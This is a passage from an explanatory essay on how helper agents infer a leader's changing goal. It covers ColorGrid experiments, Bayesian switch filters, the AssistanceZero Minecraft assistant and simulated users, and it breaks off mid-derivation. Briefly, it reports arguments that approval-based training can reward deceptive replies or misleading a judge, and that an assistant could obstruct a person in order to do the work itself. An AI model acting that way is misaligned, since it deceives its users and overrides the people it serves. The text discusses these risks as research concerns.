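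The two extreme outcomes can be understood as traps for a learner that improves by small steps. At +1/−1, a beginner that takes blocks at random loses a third of a point per block on average, and it can learn this from a modest amount of play. The follower has to do more to learn that blocks of the leader's latest colour are worth taking. It must store that colour, happen to take a matching block soon afterwards, and do so often enough to detect the pattern. It learns to avoid blocks before this happens, and then collects no further evidence. *ColorGrid* offers a similar explanation, that the leader and the follower too rarely take matching blocks in quick succession.

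At +4/−1, the follower settles for the poor strategy of taking every block because it still earns points. The density of the blocks gives an estimate of the loss. In a random layout, away from the edges, the nearest block of any colour is about 2.0 steps away on average, and the nearest block of one given colour about 3.5. Taking everything earns an average of 0.67 points per block, or about a third of a point per step. A follower that always knew the right colour would earn 4 points per block, or about 1.1 per step, more than three times as much. But a beginner that skips some blocks before it knows which ones to skip earns less than one that takes them all.

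At +2/−1, collecting indiscriminately earns zero reward on average. The follower has no incentive to take everything or to take nothing, so the weaker signal in the leader's behaviour can influence it.

The experiment used a single random seed, so each follower was trained only once. The outcomes at the two extremes are what one would expect from the arithmetic, so they would probably recur. It is less certain that another follower trained at +2/−1 would become equally selective.

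According to *ColorGrid*, the real world mostly resembles the +1/−1 case, because at any moment many possible actions would do harm and few would help. A robot that learns to do nothing in such a setting does no harm, but it is useless. Most of the remaining experiments use +1/−1.

### Why copying the last colour works

The paper compares the trained followers with a simple program that does not learn. The program waits in empty squares until the leader takes a block, then takes the shortest path to the nearest block of that colour. It changes its target colour only when the leader takes a block of a different colour. This copying follower's score, averaged over 100 random seeds, was well above that of every trained follower, including the partly selective one.

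*ColorGrid* does not analyse why so crude a rule does so well, but the reason follows from a short calculation with the paper's parameters. Suppose the leader took a red block *k* steps ago. The chance that the environment has not drawn a new colour since then is (31/32)^*k*, and in that case red still counts. If it has drawn at least once, red is the valuable colour with probability 1/3. Adding the two cases gives

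P(red still counts) = 1/3 + (2/3) · (31/32)^*k*

The table shows this probability and the average value of a red block at each age of the evidence.

| Steps since the leader's last block | Chance that its colour still counts | Value at +1/−1 | Value at +2/−1 | Value at +4/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.71 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 3.09 |
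| 20 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 2.43 |
| 43 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

At +1/−1 the probability stays above the break-even level of 1/2 for 43 steps. At the two higher rewards it never falls to the break-even level, however old the evidence is, because it always stays above 1/3.

The follower rarely has to wait anywhere near 43 steps for the leader to take a block. In another experiment, where both agents knew the goal, the pair earned 48.8 points in 128 steps. If each block counts once in that total, each agent took about one correct block every five steps. Evidence that is never more than five steps old is right about 95% of the time, so a copied block earns an average of about 0.9 points at +1/−1, compared with 1 for an oracle. Most of the remaining loss occurs in the few steps between a change of goal and the leader's next block.

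The copying follower's success depends on the leader choosing correctly. Its leader was a program that searches for the shortest path to a correct block, so the last colour the leader took was nearly always correct when it took it. If a person leading the game picked up a wrong block by accident, a copying follower would go after more blocks of that colour.

Psychologists have compared similar rules as accounts of how people infer one another's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, asked which goal it was heading for, and compared the answers with the predictions of several models. A model with a fixed goal had to treat every change of direction as noise, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.82. The correlation was 0.97 for a model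 that allowed the goal to change and 0.96 for a rule that considered only the latest movement.

That rule failed when the dot's latest movement was ambiguous but its earlier path favoured one goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people thought goal A was nearly twice as likely as B, even while the dot's latest steps fitted both equally well. If the dot then turned clearly towards B, they changed their minds at once. Only the model with a changing goal matched people's judgements in both situations.

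In the grid, a follower that watches the leader's steps faces the same ambiguity, since one step may lead towards blocks of all three colours. The block the leader takes is much clearer evidence. The copying follower ignores the steps and waits for the leader to take a block. It loses little by waiting because the leader takes the next block so soon.

### Adding a switch to the belief

Bayes' rule needs one more step if the goal can change. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, describe this step for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Before using each new observation, the robot moves some of its belief from each goal to the others, in case the person has changed her mind. If Δ is the chance of a change and there are *n* goals, the belief in goal *g* becomes

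(1 − Δ) · *b*(*g*) + Δ/(*n* − 1) · (1 − *b*(*g*))

The first term covers the case in which the goal was already *g* and stays the same, and the second covers a change to *g* from another goal. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the result. With Δ = 0, this is the ordinary update for a fixed goal. With Δ = (*n* − 1)/*n*, every goal is equally likely before each update, so earlier observations have no effect on the robot's beliefs about the current goal.

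With ColorGrid's three colours and Δ = 1/48, the first step reduces to (31/32) · *b*(*g*) + 1/96. Repeating this step *k* times from certainty, without new evidence, gives the formula for the age of the leader's last block. A Bayesian follower that saw only which blocks the leader took, and knew that the leader made no mistakes, would therefore always favour the same colour as the copying follower, but unlike that follower it would also recognise when its evidence was too old to act on.

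Δ strongly affects how fast a confident follower can revise its belief. An example is the earlier follower that gives red a probability of 0.999, with blue the only alternative, and sees the leader walk towards blue at 80–20 odds.

| Assumed chance of a change per step | Belief in red after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1/48 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
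| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

A follower that assumes the goal is permanent needs five steps to favour blue. One that uses the ColorGrid rate needs three, and one that sets Δ to 0.1, as Jain and Argall did, needs two. But if the first step towards blue was a detour, the follower using 0.1 has already lost nearly a third of its confidence in a correct belief. A higher Δ therefore helps the follower notice real changes sooner but also makes it easier to mislead.

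Jain and Argall also let the robot hold back when it is unsure. They measure its confidence by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. When the gap is below 0.3, the person keeps full control. Above that, the robot's share rises with the gap, up to 70%. In a study with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm, their method recognised goals better than earlier ones that used only the arm's distance to each object or the path it had taken. With three colours, a gap of 0.3 requires the most likely colour to have a probability of at least 0.53. A follower using this threshold would therefore be slightly more cautious than one acting at ColorGrid's break-even point at +1/−1.

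The switch step describes the grid exactly, because the new colour is unrelated to anything the leader did before. In many other tasks, part of the earlier work still counts after the goal changes. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies a cook who starts one recipe and finishes another. Someone who has fetched berries for a smoothie may decide to make a fruit parfait instead, which can also use the berries. A filter that gradually forgets all old actions loses that information.

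Their robot keeps up to three subsets of the cook's past actions and checks whether the actions in each could all belong to one recipe. If the latest action makes this impossible for every subset, the robot infers that the cook's goal has changed. It then builds new subsets that include the latest action, first dropping the old actions that appear in the fewest recipes. In the parfait example, the robot infers a change when the cook puts yogurt into a glass instead of the blender.

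In simulations with 30 recipes, Ghose and colleagues ran each of the 870 pairs of a first and second recipe three times. When the cook changed recipe, their robot settled on the new one sooner than one using a version of Jain and Argall's filter, even when 10% of her actions were mistakes. When the recipe stayed the same, the last wrong guess came about halfway through with both methods.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of detecting a break, because the new robot also chose actions to make the cook's next move more revealing. Each simulated cook changed recipe at most once, and the robot had a list of all the recipes and many of the ways to make them. A trial with a physical robot gave a similar result, but it involved only one of the researchers and one change of recipe. Looking for such a break would help a ColorGrid follower little, since a single block collected by the leader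 already shows the current goal.

### When the follower knows the goal

The trained follower may have failed because it could not infer the goal or because it could not learn to act on one. To distinguish between these explanations, *ColorGrid* tells both agents which colour is valuable and trains them together from the start, with rewards of +1 and −1 and the goal changing at the usual rate. The scores are the pair's total reward over 128 steps, averaged over three seeds after 80 million training steps.

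| Penalty for wrong blocks in training | Weight of the auxiliary loss | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises gradually | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| Rises gradually | 0 | 32.8 |
| Full from the start | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Full from the start | 0 | −1.0 |

When the full penalty applied from the start, the agents learned to avoid blocks altogether, although both were given the colour to take. An untrained network has to learn what the three numbers marking the colour mean by trying blocks of different colours, and at +1/−1 those trials lose points on average. The leader avoided blocks too, and a follower cannot infer the goal from a leader that takes none.

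The most effective remedy was *penalty annealing*, which gradually raises the penalty for a wrong block during training. The penalty is zero for the first four million steps, then rises linearly to one point at ten million. A random block is worth +1/3 of a point on average at the start and breaks even at seven million steps, when the penalty reaches half a point. Until then, an agent that still takes blocks at random gains by doing so, which gives it time to learn which colour earns points before the penalty becomes large. This is simple to arrange in simulation but much harder with a physical robot, which would need a period in which its mistakes did no damage.

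The auxiliary loss raised the score by another 16 points. Informed agents don't need to infer the goal to predict it, because it is one of the network's inputs, so the benefit must come from keeping that information available in the layers that the policy uses. The loss mattered most when blocks were scarce. On a grid with half the usual number of blocks, informed agents without the loss stopped taking blocks as soon as the penalty began to rise, despite the annealing. With κ = 0.2 they recovered and learned to take the right colour. Doubling κ to 0.4 made them worse, presumably because prediction then competed with the task. It made little difference whether the goal entered the network before or after an early layer that compresses the view of the grid.

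These results also limit what we can conclude about goal inference from the first experiment. The uninformed follower at +1/−1 was trained without annealing or the auxiliary loss, and an informed pair trained under the same conditions also learned nothing useful. The uninformed follower's failure therefore cannot show that the leader's moves were too hard to interpret.

### Attempts to rescue the uninformed follower

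Another problem is that the slower learner ends up taking no blocks when the two agents train together and the follower isn't told the goal. The faster learner also takes the right blocks near its partner, which then has few chances to earn points itself. The shared payoff doesn't prevent this, because the slower agent receives points for its partner's blocks even when it does nothing.

*ColorGrid* penalises the agents for being within ten steps of each other, to keep them apart. With this change, the follower explored while taking wrong blocks was not penalised, but went back to taking nothing when the penalty for them began to rise. Annealing gave it time to experiment, as it had the informed agents, but the uninformed follower had more to learn in that time. It had to discover both that one colour is rewarded and how to tell which one from the leader's behaviour.

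A *warm start* divides that work into two stages. The follower first trains for 80 million steps with the auxiliary loss and is given the goal colour, then continues training without being given the colour. It scored better than a follower trained from scratch, and the result was similar across the penalty schedules tested in the paper. This fits the evidence from the informed agents. A follower that can already find blocks and act on a goal only has to learn where to get the missing information.

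Another attempt gives the follower more frequent feedback. Each right block adds a small reward that grows as an agent approaches it, and each wrong block adds a small penalty. Taking a block still counts for about ten times as much. The follower still performed poorly, and *ColorGrid* suggests that the average penalty for exploring was still too high. Even with more frequent feedback, the follower doesn't know which colour is right. The same step towards a red block brings a reward in one episode and a penalty in the next, and only the leader's behaviour distinguishes the two.

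The last test varies the chance that the goal changes at each step, using 0, 25%, 50% and 75%, to check whether the changing goal makes the grid difficult. Reward does not differ significantly across these settings. A follower should do best when the goal never changes, so this suggests that the training fails for other reasons, such as scarce rewards.

But the chosen rates are much higher than the usual 2.08%. If they are chances of an actual change, as the usual rate is, then at 25% the probability that the leader's last colour is still the goal stays above the break-even level for only two steps. At 50% it falls to that level after one step, and at 75% the last colour is by then the least likely of the three. Even a leader could hardly reach a block before its colour stopped counting. A well-trained pair would therefore have scored far higher at 0 than at any of the other rates, so the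 flat result is evidence that these agents were not exploiting even a permanent goal. We can learn little from it about how a competent follower would cope with moderate rates of change, such as 1%, 5% or 10%.

*ColorGrid* also suggests that the follower may learn roughly when the goal will change. The follower can't learn this if the chance of a change is constant, because the time since the last change doesn't help predict the next one.

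### Predicting the goal first

*ColorGrid* describes its experiments as exploratory and favours running many different tests over repeating each one many times. All of its trained followers use the same version of PPO, with one set of standard settings that the paper did not fully optimise. The leaders are programs that collect the correct blocks efficiently without considering what the follower might infer. The results show that this version of PPO has trouble exploring when mistakes are penalised, and the copying follower shows that the task is feasible. They don't show that reinforcement learning in general would fail, or that a follower that succeeded with these leaders would succeed with a person.

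The paper suggests first training a network to imitate the copying follower and then improving it by reinforcement learning, which would avoid the wasteful period of random exploration. It also suggests rewarding the follower only for what its action adds to the value of the leader's action, so that it no longer receives credit for blocks it had no part in collecting. A third suggestion is to have the follower estimate the leader's reward function directly, by inverse reinforcement learning.

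In a paper in the *ToM4AI 2025* workshop proceedings (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh propose a more general way to divide the problem. In their example, a leader is either hungry or thirsty, and a follower can bring food or water. The follower would first predict the leader's goal from its actions, using an existing goal-recognition method, and then give that prediction to the network that learns the policy. Mirsky and colleagues expect this to speed up learning, but they report no experiments. Their plan goes further than the auxiliary loss, which makes the network predict the goal without passing that prediction to the policy.

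The informed agents in ColorGrid test the second half of this plan under ideal conditions, because being told the goal is equivalent to having a predictor that is never wrong. Without penalty annealing, those agents still learned to do nothing, so a good predictor would need to come with some protection against penalties for early mistakes. The first half looks easy by comparison, at least with an efficient leader, since remembering one colour is nearly enough.

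A real predictor would sometimes be wrong, so it also matters whether it passes on its full belief or only the most likely colour. If it passes on only the colour, the policy receives the same input five steps and fifty steps after the leader's last block. At +1/−1, taking a block of that colour gains 0.80 points on average in the first case and loses 0.06 in the second. A policy that receives the full belief can learn to take the block in the first case and leave it in the second.

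## Building houses in Minecraft: planning under uncertainty about the goal

*AssistanceZero* puts a goal predictor inside a planner and tests it on house-building in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house laid over the building site. The assistant sees the site and everything the person does there, but not the blueprint. They cannot send each other messages, and the target house stays the same throughout the episode.

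The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A player has over 20,000 possible actions, counting every position and kind of block, but few are valid at any moment. The players share a reward equal to the decrease in the number of placements and removals still needed to finish the house. A correct placement or removal therefore earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point, as in the +1/−1 version of ColorGrid.

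The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. The researchers shrank the larger houses to fit the site. They set some of the houses aside for testing, so the assistant had not seen any of the test houses before.

### Too many houses to list

QMDP solves a decision problem for each goal, which is infeasible with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The entropy bound is of little use either. If all the houses were equally likely, it would allow about 1,329 refused offers, while a simulated person building alone places and breaks only about 200 blocks. An assistant can help only because people's houses are regular. A row of stones along the ground usually continues to a corner, and a roof that slopes on one side usually slopes on the other. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, with very little knowledge of the house, but it needs to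 know a lot to add the final decorations.

The assistant's network predicts the house one position at a time. For each of the 1,100 positions, it gives a probability to each of the ten possible contents, which makes 11,000 probabilities in all. None of them is ever exactly zero, so the network doesn't rule out any house completely. But a very unusual house can start with such a low probability that the assistant is slow to recognise it.

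Predicting each position separately loses some information. Suppose a wall will be either three or four blocks high, with equal probability, and a fourth row would take ten blocks. The network should give each of those ten positions a 0.5 probability of holding a block, but this leaves out the fact that either all ten blocks will be placed or none will. The omission doesn't affect the expected reward of the next action, because the reward is a sum over positions. It would matter for later predictions, but the network recomputes those from the whole history. Once the person places one block in the fourth row, the probabilities for the other nine should rise together.

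### Searching with predictions

The algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, which requires the outcome and reward of each move. The Minecraft assistant has neither, because the outcome depends on the person's move and the reward depends on which house the person wants, which is hidden from the assistant.

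AssistanceZero fills both gaps with a single network that takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs. One is the goal prediction described above, and another is the probability of each action the person might take next. The other two come from AlphaZero: a policy, which suggests actions for the assistant, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come.

The search builds a tree of possible futures, starting from the real history *h*. At each point in the tree, it picks the assistant action *a* with the highest score:

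*Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* · π(*a* | *h*) · √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*))

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that took action *a*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. π is the policy's probability for *a*, *N*(*h*) counts the simulations that have chosen an action at this point, and *N*(*h*, *a*) counts those that chose *a*. The constant *c* is 1. After 25 simulations, an action with probability 0.4 and nine tries gets a bonus of 0.4 × 5/10 = 0.2. An untried action with probability 0.1 gets 0.1 × 5/1 = 0.5, so the search will probably try it soon.

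Next, the search draws an action for the person from the network's prediction and adds both actions to the history, which becomes *h′*. It estimates what the two actions earned by averaging over possible houses θ:

estimated reward = Σ *P*(θ | *h′*) · *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)

Here *a*_H is the person's action and *a*_R the assistant's. The sum covers all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but because the reward adds up over positions, the 11,000 probabilities are enough to compute the sum.

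In practice, the algorithm evaluates the person's action using its updated belief after that action, since placing a stone is evidence that a stone belongs there. It evaluates the assistant's action using the earlier belief, because that action provides no information about the house. Using two beliefs leaves the average unchanged but makes the result depend less on which human action the search sampled.

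The simulation continues until it reaches a history not yet in the tree. The search then uses the network's value for that history, instead of simulating the rest of the game, to update every *Q* along the path. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in tests, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

During training, the assistant plays with a simulated person. After each batch of play, the trainer adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the choices made by the search, its value closer to the rewards that followed, and its goal and human-action predictions closer to the true house and the person's actual next action. A fifth loss term discourages the goal prediction from drifting too far from what it was during play, because the network tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Without that term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2%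 to 18.1%, although the margins of error overlap. Without the network's memory, the share fell to about zero, even though the input marks which player last changed each position.

### When to build and when to wait

The assistant has no hand-set confidence threshold. Placing a stone breaks even on immediate reward when the probability that it belongs there is 0.5, as in ColorGrid at +1/−1. The assistant therefore gains on average by placing a stone it thinks is 80% likely to belong and loses by placing one it thinks is 45% likely to.

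The search can also favor waiting. In the wall example, placing the first block of the doubtful fourth row gains nothing on average. But if the person is about to reach that part of the wall, she starts a fourth row in half of the simulated futures, and the assistant can then add nine blocks with little risk. The search tree includes these futures because simulated human actions change the predictions that follow them. Unlike QMDP, the search models the assistant as learning the goal only from what the person does. AssistanceZero discounts later rewards, so that a point 14 steps away counts for only about half a point now. This gives the assistant a reason to do work it is sure of while it waits.

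The same calculation explains how the assistant handles corrections, although nobody programmed a rule for them. In one game it built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. When the person removes a block, the assistant lowers its probability that the rest of the row belongs in the house. Once that probability drops below one half, removing those blocks has a positive expected reward.

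### Building a simulated person

Training takes millions of steps, far more than real people could provide, so the assistant needs a simulated partner. The researchers compared eight such partners.

Two of the eight models learned only from the reward. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann-rational model, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more learned by imitating recordings of people who could see the blueprint. The five people made only 18 recordings, half alone and half with an experienced player helping. One model learned from the recordings made alone, one from those made with the helper, and one from all of them. The last three models each combined one of the imitation models with tree search, using a method called piKL. The search starts from the imitation model's probabilities and shifts them towards actions that earn more reward.

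The table compares four of these models with people. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) for the actions people took, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The last two columns give the share of the house that each model completed in a given time when building alone.

| Simulated person | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House after 5 minutes | House after 20 minutes |
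|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

The models that learned only from reward predicted people very badly and built far too fast. This is a reason for caution about the Boltzmann formula, which most of the assistants discussed so far use in some form. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model was slightly less accurate than pure imitation but kept close to the human pace. This balance depends on the relative weight of reward and imitation, which the researchers tuned. With more weight on reward, the model outpaced people in the first ten minutes, and with more weight on imitation it fell behind them.

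The piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its search never chooses a block to inform the assistant. Any tendency to place blocks this way could come only from the recordings in which people had a helper.

To see what happens when the human model is wrong, the researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. In most pairings the assistant still saved the simulated person work without reducing how much of the house was finished. The assistants trained with piKL models did best. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, probably because they treated ordinary detours as stronger evidence about the goal than they were, as a follower does when it sets β too high. For their later experiments, the researchers chose the piKL model that was based on all the recordings.

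### Why PPO did not learn to help

PPO, the method that failed in ColorGrid, was also the first method tried here. It could easily build a house when it knew the blueprint, but without the blueprint it learned to build almost nothing, a failure much like that of the ColorGrid followers at +1/−1. The shared reward made learning even harder because it also depended on the person's actions, which the assistant barely controlled.

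The researchers tried 21 combinations of changes to PPO. The table shows the main ones, tested over 1,000 episodes on new houses with an imitation model simulating the person. "Human actions" counts only the blocks that the simulated person placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
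| PPO without memory | 72.4 ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2 ± 0.7 |
| Also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 3.5 ± 0.7 |
| Also trained to place the right blocks | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |

AssistanceZero built more than a quarter of the house and saved the simulated person 42 actions, while the best version of PPO saved 9. That version of PPO was no longer playing an assistance game, because it received no reward for the person's work. *AssistanceZero* warns that this kind of reward could be dangerous, since an assistant could get more of it by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

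Adding a goal prediction to PPO's training, like the auxiliary loss in ColorGrid, did not improve its performance. The best version without the prediction built 7.2% of the house, and the same version with it built 2.8%. This suggests that predicting the goal is not enough unless the prediction also guides the choice of action, as Mirsky and colleagues proposed. In AssistanceZero, the prediction guides action through the search. By the end of training, the policy had learned to make the search's choices and did just as well without it, as the last row of the table shows.

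The comparison doesn't show how much each part of the algorithm contributes, because it changes the prediction, the search and the training method at once. AssistanceZero also trained for longer, about 8.2 million steps of play to PPO's 4.9 million. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gap in performance, since PPO had settled into doing very little.

### Building with real people

The researchers also built two assistants that imitate people, using the methods developers use to build language models. The first resembles a code-completion tool. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the blueprint removed, and it acts mainly when it is confident in its prediction. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced helper in the recordings, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

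When the piKL model played the person, the two imitators barely helped. The person needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which is 27% fewer than alone. A model that predicts the builder's next block has learned to do what she was about to do anyway, whereas a good helper works on something else. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine recordings of a real helper to copy. AssistanceZero had millions of steps of practice and was shown the true house after each one. The result is therefore better evidence about the value of practice with a simulated person than about how far imitation could go with plenty of data.

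Sixteen people then took part in a study, each with a different house that none of the assistants had seen before. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the blueprint. Participants did not know which assistant they had. People get faster at a house they have already built, so the researchers varied the order of the four conditions to balance this effect.

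Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (*p* < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness an average of 3.1 ± 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human helper. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and said the fine-tuned assistant didn't help at all.

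This is better evidence than a simulation, because the assistant had practised only with a model of five other people. But the study is small, and all the houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so it doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone build something else, such as a bridge.

### The case against training on approval

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *AssistanceZero* argues that this can reward deception, because people sometimes approve of a reply that only looks helpful. It also argues that, because the ratings normally cover one reply at a time, training gives the model little reason to ask a question now to improve a later answer, or to hedge when it is unsure what the user wants. In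 an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's goal itself and on the whole interaction, so giving the user a false impression of success does not increase the reward, but finding out what she wants helps to.

The paper sketches how to train a language model this way. The actions are messages, and the hidden goals come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model plays the user, who knows the task, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would still have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

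The argument about deception is strongest when a program can measure success directly, as it can in Minecraft because the program chose the goal house. A judge of essays has to form an opinion, and an assistant might learn to mislead the judge instead of the user. The paper therefore claims only that the assistant would have less incentive to deceive, since the judge knows the task and is as capable as the assistant. Hidden tests are harder to fool than a judge, but the assistant is rewarded only for what the tests cover.

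The Minecraft experiments test neither objection, because the assistant cannot ask questions and the researchers did not train a competing assistant on approval ratings. They give practical reasons for not training one. RLHF normally compares single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are movements, and nobody can say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Their fine-tuned assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF.

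### The need for a realistic user

Training by assistance game replaces human raters with a simulated human and a distribution of goals, which must resemble real users and their goals. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the realism of the simulated human matters, using a method similar to the one above. They summarised users' goals in real chatbot conversations and gave each summary to a simulated user. The assistant had to infer the goal from the conversation. Language models given the goal then scored the whole exchange.

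They compared several simulated users based on the same language model. The simplest was the model instructed to play a user, and another was the model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The table gives the judges' scores, out of 100, for assistants trained with each of these two.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
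| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on a separate set of messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The first assistant seems to have improved by 20 points when judged only with its own training partner, but the improvement vanished with real people. In a study of writing tasks with 283 participants, people preferred it to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time. Using a larger language model to role-play the user brought no significant gain, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. As in Minecraft, the assistants that helped most were trained with models based on records of human behaviour.

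In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who acted as customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected to mistakes. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Giving all the information at the start is especially damaging in an assistance game, because an assistant that is told the whole goal in the first message gets no practice at inferring it.

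The same study gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning on real messages works in general. UserLM-8B, a fairly small model fine-tuned on the same kind of chat records that Suh and colleagues used, scored only 62.0, below most of the role-playing models that Zhou and colleagues tested. People asking a chatbot for help with an essay behave differently from people trying to change a flight. A simulated user may therefore need data from the task at hand, so the method would still require human data, in the form of recordings of people's behaviour instead of their ratings. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source version of the Minecraft assistant that collects such recordings as people play and uses them to train the next version, but it gives no results.

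*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) addresses the same mismatch in assistants that use software tools. It describes the standard remedy as training assistants under the disturbances they are expected to meet in use, such as simulated users who make ambiguous requests.

The distribution of goals is harder to supply for a language assistant than for a builder, because there are unlimited possible requests and a request does not divide into positions that a network can predict one by one. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, say that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle such goals. Their assistant asks a language model to propose a few possible intentions, five in one of their experiments, and to weigh each by how well it fits the conversation so far. The assistant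 then uses these weights to plan one step ahead, and needs no training of its own.

This again gives the assistant a short list of goals, but now it can rewrite the list after every message. If the language model never proposes the user's true intention, that intention still gets no weight. In their tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that played the user, so it could not rely on a perfect leader model. However, both were language models, and the method has not yet been tested with real users.

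## Leaders who act so that their goal can be read

The simulated people used to train the Minecraft assistant never planned a move just to inform it, but a real person who knows a helper is watching might. A *pedagogic* leader chooses actions partly because they reveal the goal, and a *pragmatic* follower takes this into account when interpreting those actions. A *literal* follower assumes the leader acts without considering what the follower will infer.

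*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) compares a literal robot with a pragmatic one in a cooking game. A person wants soup, though the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its belief. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it infers soup and helps her make it.

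In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a pair without this kind of reasoning. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the human acts almost at random and can't signal much. The simulated humans behaved just as their robots assumed, so the gains depend on both sides reasoning in the same way.

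This reasoning takes a lot of computation. The robot's inference should depend on how the human chooses her actions, and her choice depends on what she expects the robot to infer. Fisac and colleagues solve for both at once, which still requires a form of POMDP planning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which a much shorter calculation gives the best answer.

### A chain of four models

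Their example is a building game with two possible shapes, each made of four blocks. The first two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape, an L, needs one block at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape she wants. She places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns a point for both players and each wrong one loses a point.

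The robot works through a chain of four models, each of which responds to the one before:

1. The *human acting alone* chooses blocks that suit her shape and ignores the robot. She follows the Boltzmann formula.
2. The *literal robot* assumes that it is watching the first human. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and usually picks the reply with the highest expected reward.
3. The *pedagogic human* predicts how the literal robot would reply to each of her possible blocks, and prefers the block that leads to the best joint result.
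4. The *pragmatic robot* assumes that it is watching the pedagogic human, updates its belief accordingly and picks the best reply.

The fourth model is the robot that actually plays. It simulates the other three to work out what the human's block means.

### The literal robot's ceiling

Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of *b*, and the human places her block at the side. If she wants the low shape, this is her only good move. If she wants the tall shape, a side block and a top block are equally good, since she needs one of each. A perfectly rational human acting alone would therefore place a side block with probability 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Bayes' rule gives

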